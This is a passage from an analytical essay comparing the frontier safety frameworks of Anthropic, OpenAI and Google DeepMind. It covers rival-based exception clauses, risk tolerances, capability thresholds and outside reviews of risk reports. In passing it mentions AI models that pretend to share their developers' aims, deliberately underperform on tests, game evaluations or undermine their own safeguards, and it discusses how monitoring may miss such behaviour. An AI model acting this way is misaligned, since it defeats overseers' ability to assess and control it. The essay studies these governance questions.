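Anthropic had taken the opposite view in 2023. In a footnote to version 1.0, it warned of a "race to the bottom" and stated that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. By October 2024 Anthropic had widened the exception. In another footnote, it said it might lower its own requirements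 if any rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk, because its own contribution to the total risk would be small. In 2026 Anthropic moved this reasoning into the policy's introduction.

This is very close to the "white knight clause" that Campos attacked in 2023, which would have let a developer keep scaling because its rivals were more dangerous. The conditions are also similar. If Anthropic relies on such an argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare itself with its competitors, set out the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to get governments to act. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, must both approve. The publication requirement is an improvement on a private decision, but the 2023 clause was an exception to a general promise to stop, which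 Anthropic has since dropped.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety case, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but this does not commit it to doing so.

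The argument about rivals is partly reasonable, since a pause by one company might do little good and a promise that the company would abandon under pressure is worth less than it appears. But the argument depends on Anthropic being safer than whoever would take its place, and Anthropic is the judge of that. As Campos pointed out in 2023, every leading company can make the same argument. It also leaves out the effect on rivals, who may find it easier to drop their own promises once Anthropic has dropped its.

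### Still no risk tolerance

Version 3.4 doesn't state a risk tolerance. Anthropic aims to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low" and wants developers to show that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to succeed, but it gives no probability for either. The policy is also less precise about severity than it was in 2023, when it defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It now refers generally to "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", though it gives the COVID-19 pandemic as a benchmark for new biological and chemical weapons.

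Anthropic must explain in regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, rather than keep those risks below a set limit. Under this test, a company can accept more risk whenever it expects more benefit, whereas a risk tolerance would require it to stop once the risk exceeded a fixed level. The reports, due every three to six months, must at least describe the risk that remains after safeguards, even when rivals' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment "low" in its headings, and the policy does not require Anthropic to quantify either term.

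The other new document is a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them by launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Public goals may well help a safety team get staff and money, but a company that misses one doesn't have to hold back a model.

Events in 2026 made SaferAI's warning about moving goalposts look stronger than it did in 2024. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of being able to automate an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met only if a model can substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost,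 or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. The July amendment also specified that the threshold isn't met if AI is merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

The practical loss was smaller than this suggests. The old threshold mainly required Anthropic to argue that its models' misaligned goals weren't dangerous. Anthropic now has to address that danger in every risk report, and it had started writing such reports before the threshold required it to. Still, the new threshold is much higher, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

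### What outside reviewers could establish

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its officers, board or trust decide whether the redactions are that heavy. The trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026. METR has reviewed parts of both risk reports. It is knowledgeable but not a complete outsider, since it advised Anthropic on version 1.0 of the policy under its old name.

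Its first review, in May 2026, shows that outside criticism can have some effect. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then published the original review alongside an updated one that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic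 showed them but withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

However, Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusions but couldn't check the evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but a veto is incompatible with the freedom to publish that the policy promises full external reviewers. METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators, and expected later reviews to follow different rules.

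METR got much deeper access for its next assessment, which covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is useful to outsiders because it concerns whether the models have already reached that threshold.

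Readers can't follow most of the reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it.

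## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

OpenAI has rewritten its Preparedness Framework only once, in April 2025, while Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) has gone through four versions since May 2024. OpenAI describes its capability thresholds in some detail but is vague about how safe a model must be once it crosses one. Google DeepMind has nearly the opposite weakness, since it ties its thresholds to specific security levels but has made the thresholds themselves harder to check.

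### What OpenAI kept from the beta

Under the December 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI would deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and would keep developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

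In *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, SaferAI told OpenAI that the beta version of the framework improved on Anthropic's policy in several ways. OpenAI planned to test its models each time effective computing power doubled, while Anthropic waited for it to quadruple. OpenAI also planned safety drills and a process for finding unknown risks, and let its board overrule the chief executive.

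Of these, only the board's power clearly remains in version 2. OpenAI gave drills a lower priority in favor of continuously attacking its own safeguards. It now tests models before major releases, and earlier in training if its forecasts suggest a severe risk, but no longer at a fixed interval. Stelling and colleagues gave it 0% for test frequency. Version 2 also drops the beta's dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk, although OpenAI still reviews its categories periodically. The change log in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions the drills but not the loss of fixed-interval testing or the workstream.

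Version 2 has a stricter test for which dangers OpenAI tracks. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a separate list of "research categories", partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It also moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to that list, and added sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

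OpenAI requires a risk to be "measurable" before tracking it, which is an odd condition by Campos's standard. A danger isn't smaller because nobody can measure it yet, and by the logic of his 2023 essay, such a danger calls for more caution. OpenAI does attach some duties to risks outside its tracked categories. For example, if a model can undermine its own safeguards and has crossed a threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would hold anyway.

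OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company will instead handle it through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI argues that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and mostly needs society-level solutions. Stelling and colleagues complain that OpenAI doesn't explain why the excluded categories fail its criteria. This is a little harsh, since OpenAI gives a full paragraph of reasons on nuclear weapons, but its case against tracking persuasion is thin.

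### High, Critical and "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI also cut its four ratings to two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented one. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is a strength because if OpenAI compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, the baseline would keep rising, and a series of small steps might never count as meaningful.

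The beta also rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. In version 2, only the Critical threshold covers experts, and it requires the new threat to be "highly dangerous", comparable to agents in the US government's most serious class. A model that helped an expert invent a lesser weapon would apparently cross neither threshold. The change log doesn't mention this change either.

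OpenAI's self-improvement category has the only threshold with much quantitative detail. A model is Critical if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, say four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. At that pace, OpenAI would have developed about three generations of models in three months before the threshold was met. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but doesn't say how it would recognise such an agent.

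Before OpenAI releases a model rated High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For models rated Critical, it must also have them during development. OpenAI hasn't yet specified which safeguards would be sufficient at the Critical level, so it promises to halt development if a model reaches it, which is a firmer commitment than any Anthropic still makes.

Under the beta, OpenAI tested a model again after adding safeguards to see whether its rating had dropped, a method it now calls flawed. SaferAI had warned that a developer who adjusts a model until it just passes may end up selecting models that are good at gaming the test. The new approach avoids this by judging capabilities and safeguards separately, but it also removes the beta's pass mark. OpenAI promises to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, which is what Campos calls a key control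 indicator, but it publishes no values. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, called version 2 clearly better than the beta, especially for covering misaligned models used inside the company, but found the safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also objected that OpenAI says almost nothing about how sure it must be that safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

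The security rules have the same gap. SaferAI had wanted High models to be safe from theft even by a state willing to spend billions. OpenAI lists many sound practices for High models, including strong authentication and independent audits, but doesn't name a class of attacker that these practices must stop. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 10% for defining how much security is enough.

### The clause on rivals

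OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards because of what a rival does. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements for that type of capability. It attached three conditions:

- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
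- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change;
- its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to back this up.

The last condition is better than anything in the "white knight clause" that Campos attacked in 2023, because OpenAI would have to offer evidence that it was still the safer company. But it compares OpenAI with a rival that has already failed. In the earlier example, the company tolerated a risk of 1 in 10,000, so its safeguards had to remove 90% of an unprotected risk of 1 in 1,000. If a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards remove only 50%, the company could weaken its own until they removed only 60% and still be more protective. The remaining risk would be 4 in 10,000, four times its tolerance.

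The company could also argue that it had met the first condition, because attackers would use the rival's model instead. This is a fair argument for misuse, at least if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to get. It fails for a model that might do harm on its own initiative, because a second badly controlled model adds to the danger from the first. OpenAI applies the clause to all three tracked categories, including self-improvement, and to both High and Critical capabilities.

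OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One of the factors it lists is the baseline risk from other companies' models. The three conditions don't apply to these decisions, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because a rival was careless, without announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

### Who decides at OpenAI

SaferAI ranked OpenAI second, one point behind Anthropic. OpenAI scored highest of the twelve companies on identifying risks, with 32%, and got 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders that reviews test results and safeguards and recommends whether to release a model. It also got 90% for the board's safety committee and for its methods of drawing out a model's full abilities in tests.

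The advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members and chair, makes the final decision on each release and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI says its leaders can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This rule isn't limited to emergencies, where it would be sensible and for which OpenAI has a separate fast-track procedure. The board is a stronger check because its safety committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision. However, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to wait for the board before releasing a model.

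After the beta, SaferAI asked OpenAI to put outsiders on the advisory group, but OpenAI didn't do so in version 2. The group may seek outside opinions, and OpenAI will have outsiders test a model or its safeguards if it thinks the release warrants this and suitable testers are available. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 25% for outside checks on its safeguards against misuse, and 0% both for having an executive risk officer and for internal audit.

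SaferAI's first request in its comments on the beta was for OpenAI to translate each capability threshold into a likelihood and severity of harm. It sketched how to begin. In one scenario, an employee leaks a model and a terrorist uses it to kill 1% of the population. Analysts would estimate the chance of each step from data where they had any, such as leaks at comparable companies, and otherwise from structured surveys of experts. SaferAI thought that even a range as wide as 0.1% to 1% would help. If that were the chance of the whole scenario, and the population were the world's eight billion people, the expected toll would be between 80,000 and 800,000 deaths:

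8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 80,000

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 800,000

Version 2 contains no estimate of this kind. OpenAI defines severe harm but gives no probability for it, so it still doesn't state a risk tolerance. Speaking of AI companies in general, Campos told Semafor that summer that writing their plans down had been a big step for many of them, but that many plans were still far from what experts consider adequate.

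Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework is probably still in force. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The new document has a section on deciding when a systemic risk is acceptable, so it is now the natural place for a risk tolerance. OpenAI notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently and that the Preparedness Framework covers practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic had already published a separate compliance document in December 2025. Having separate documents may weaken the legal force of the older frameworks, because a company can put the promises it must keep in one document and its more ambitious ones in another.

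### Google DeepMind's shifting thresholds

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). Version 2.0, from February 2025, also addressed deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). Version 3.0, from September 2025, also covered harmful manipulation, a danger close to the one OpenAI had dropped five months earlier. Stelling and colleagues found that only Google DeepMind covered all four of the areas they looked for.

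They were much less happy with how Google DeepMind had reworded its thresholds. One CCL concerns AI that speeds up AI research. As they quote it, version 2.0 described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0 this became "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

The older wording gave the baseline years and roughly how big the change had to be, so readers could compare both with published estimates of AI progress. It still didn't specify what to measure. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year in the baseline period, "2x" could mean twentyfold growth in a year or two years of progress in one, which is hundredfold growth. The newer wording omits both the years and the factor, so Google DeepMind could choose an unusually fast period as its baseline, and nobody outside the company could show that it had broken its own rule.

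Other thresholds also became less specific. Version 2.0 had two cybersecurity thresholds with numerical benchmarks, and version 3.0 has one shared definition. For biological and similar weapons, Google DeepMind replaced references to particular scientific protocols with "uplift in reference scenarios". Outsiders can check this only if they know the scenarios and how much uplift meets the threshold.

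Google DeepMind (2025) described the same revision as an improvement that "sharpened" the definitions to single out the threats that need the strictest handling. Both accounts could be right, since a definition can pick out graver threats and still be harder to test. The new wording may well help a company decide where to spend its effort, but it makes the company harder to hold to its word.

Google DeepMind loosened other promises in version 3.0. It had said it "will" update a released model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe enough), but changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". It replaced the three named internal councils responsible for decisions with an "appropriate governance function". It also began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks as a reason to release a model. Stelling and colleagues found no such provision in version 2.0, and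 object that Google DeepMind gives no method for balancing safety against innovation.

They lowered Google DeepMind's marks on at least four criteria because of these changes. As with xAI, the overall score did not reflect the backsliding. It was 20% both in July 2025, before version 3.0, and in the later study.

### Campos on Google and Gemini 2.5

In July 2025 Campos told TIME that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. He also said the company had released Gemini 2.5 without sharing safety information, which he called an "egregious failure".

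The second complaint concerns Google's conduct, which SaferAI's scores don't cover. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that two weeks later Google still hadn't published a safety report, an apparent breach of promises it made to the US government and at international summits. About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card, which an AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

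The dispute grew in August, when British lawmakers wrote to the company. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes their letter as calling the delay a "failure to honour" what Google had promised in Seoul. *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Google confirmed it had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after the release. Google said it had also shared the model with outside experts, including the testing organisation Apollo Research.

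Campos was right that the public got the model before the safety information. Google had first offered the model as a "preview", but that is a weak excuse because the public could already use it. By the time Campos spoke to TIME, however, Google had published some safety information, although it was late and lacked detail.

Google DeepMind told TIME that the new ratings "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts" or all industry benchmarks, and that its approach to safety extends well beyond what they captured. This is true of SaferAI's rating, which covered only the written framework. But Campos had already acknowledged that Google does good research. His first complaint was that it doesn't commit to continuing that research, and the reply doesn't answer this. The statement, as TIME quoted it, didn't mention Gemini 2.5.

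Google has since made the disclosures that Campos faulted it for omitting in the spring of 2025, at least for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page now features that model and offers safety reports with full test results and mitigation plans. But in version 3.0 of its framework, the company still didn't commit to publishing test results for future models. It only aimed to tell the authorities if a model reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) and posed a material risk to public safety.

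### Version 3.1

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026, and it was still the latest version on the company's list in July. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary, describes two main changes. The first is a set of Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, which trigger assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Stelling and colleagues had marked Google DeepMind down for having only one threshold level in most areas, and the new levels add a second where they apply. Whether they also make the thresholds easier to check depends on how precisely Google DeepMind has worded them.

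The second change is a higher security standard for models that people could misuse. RAND, an American research institute, ranks security levels by the attackers they can stop. Google DeepMind now commits to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic had narrowed its protection against insiders eleven months earlier. The new standard is the sort of solid commitment that Campos had said Google lacked, though there is no evidence that his criticism prompted it.

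Neither change sets a risk tolerance. Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind has promised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", meaning that it will decide case by case whether a risk is acceptable. That version tied its CCLs to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase or giving a probability. For misaligned models, Google DeepMind declined to set any criteria for acceptable risk, on the grounds that its CCLs for them were exploratory and illustrative.
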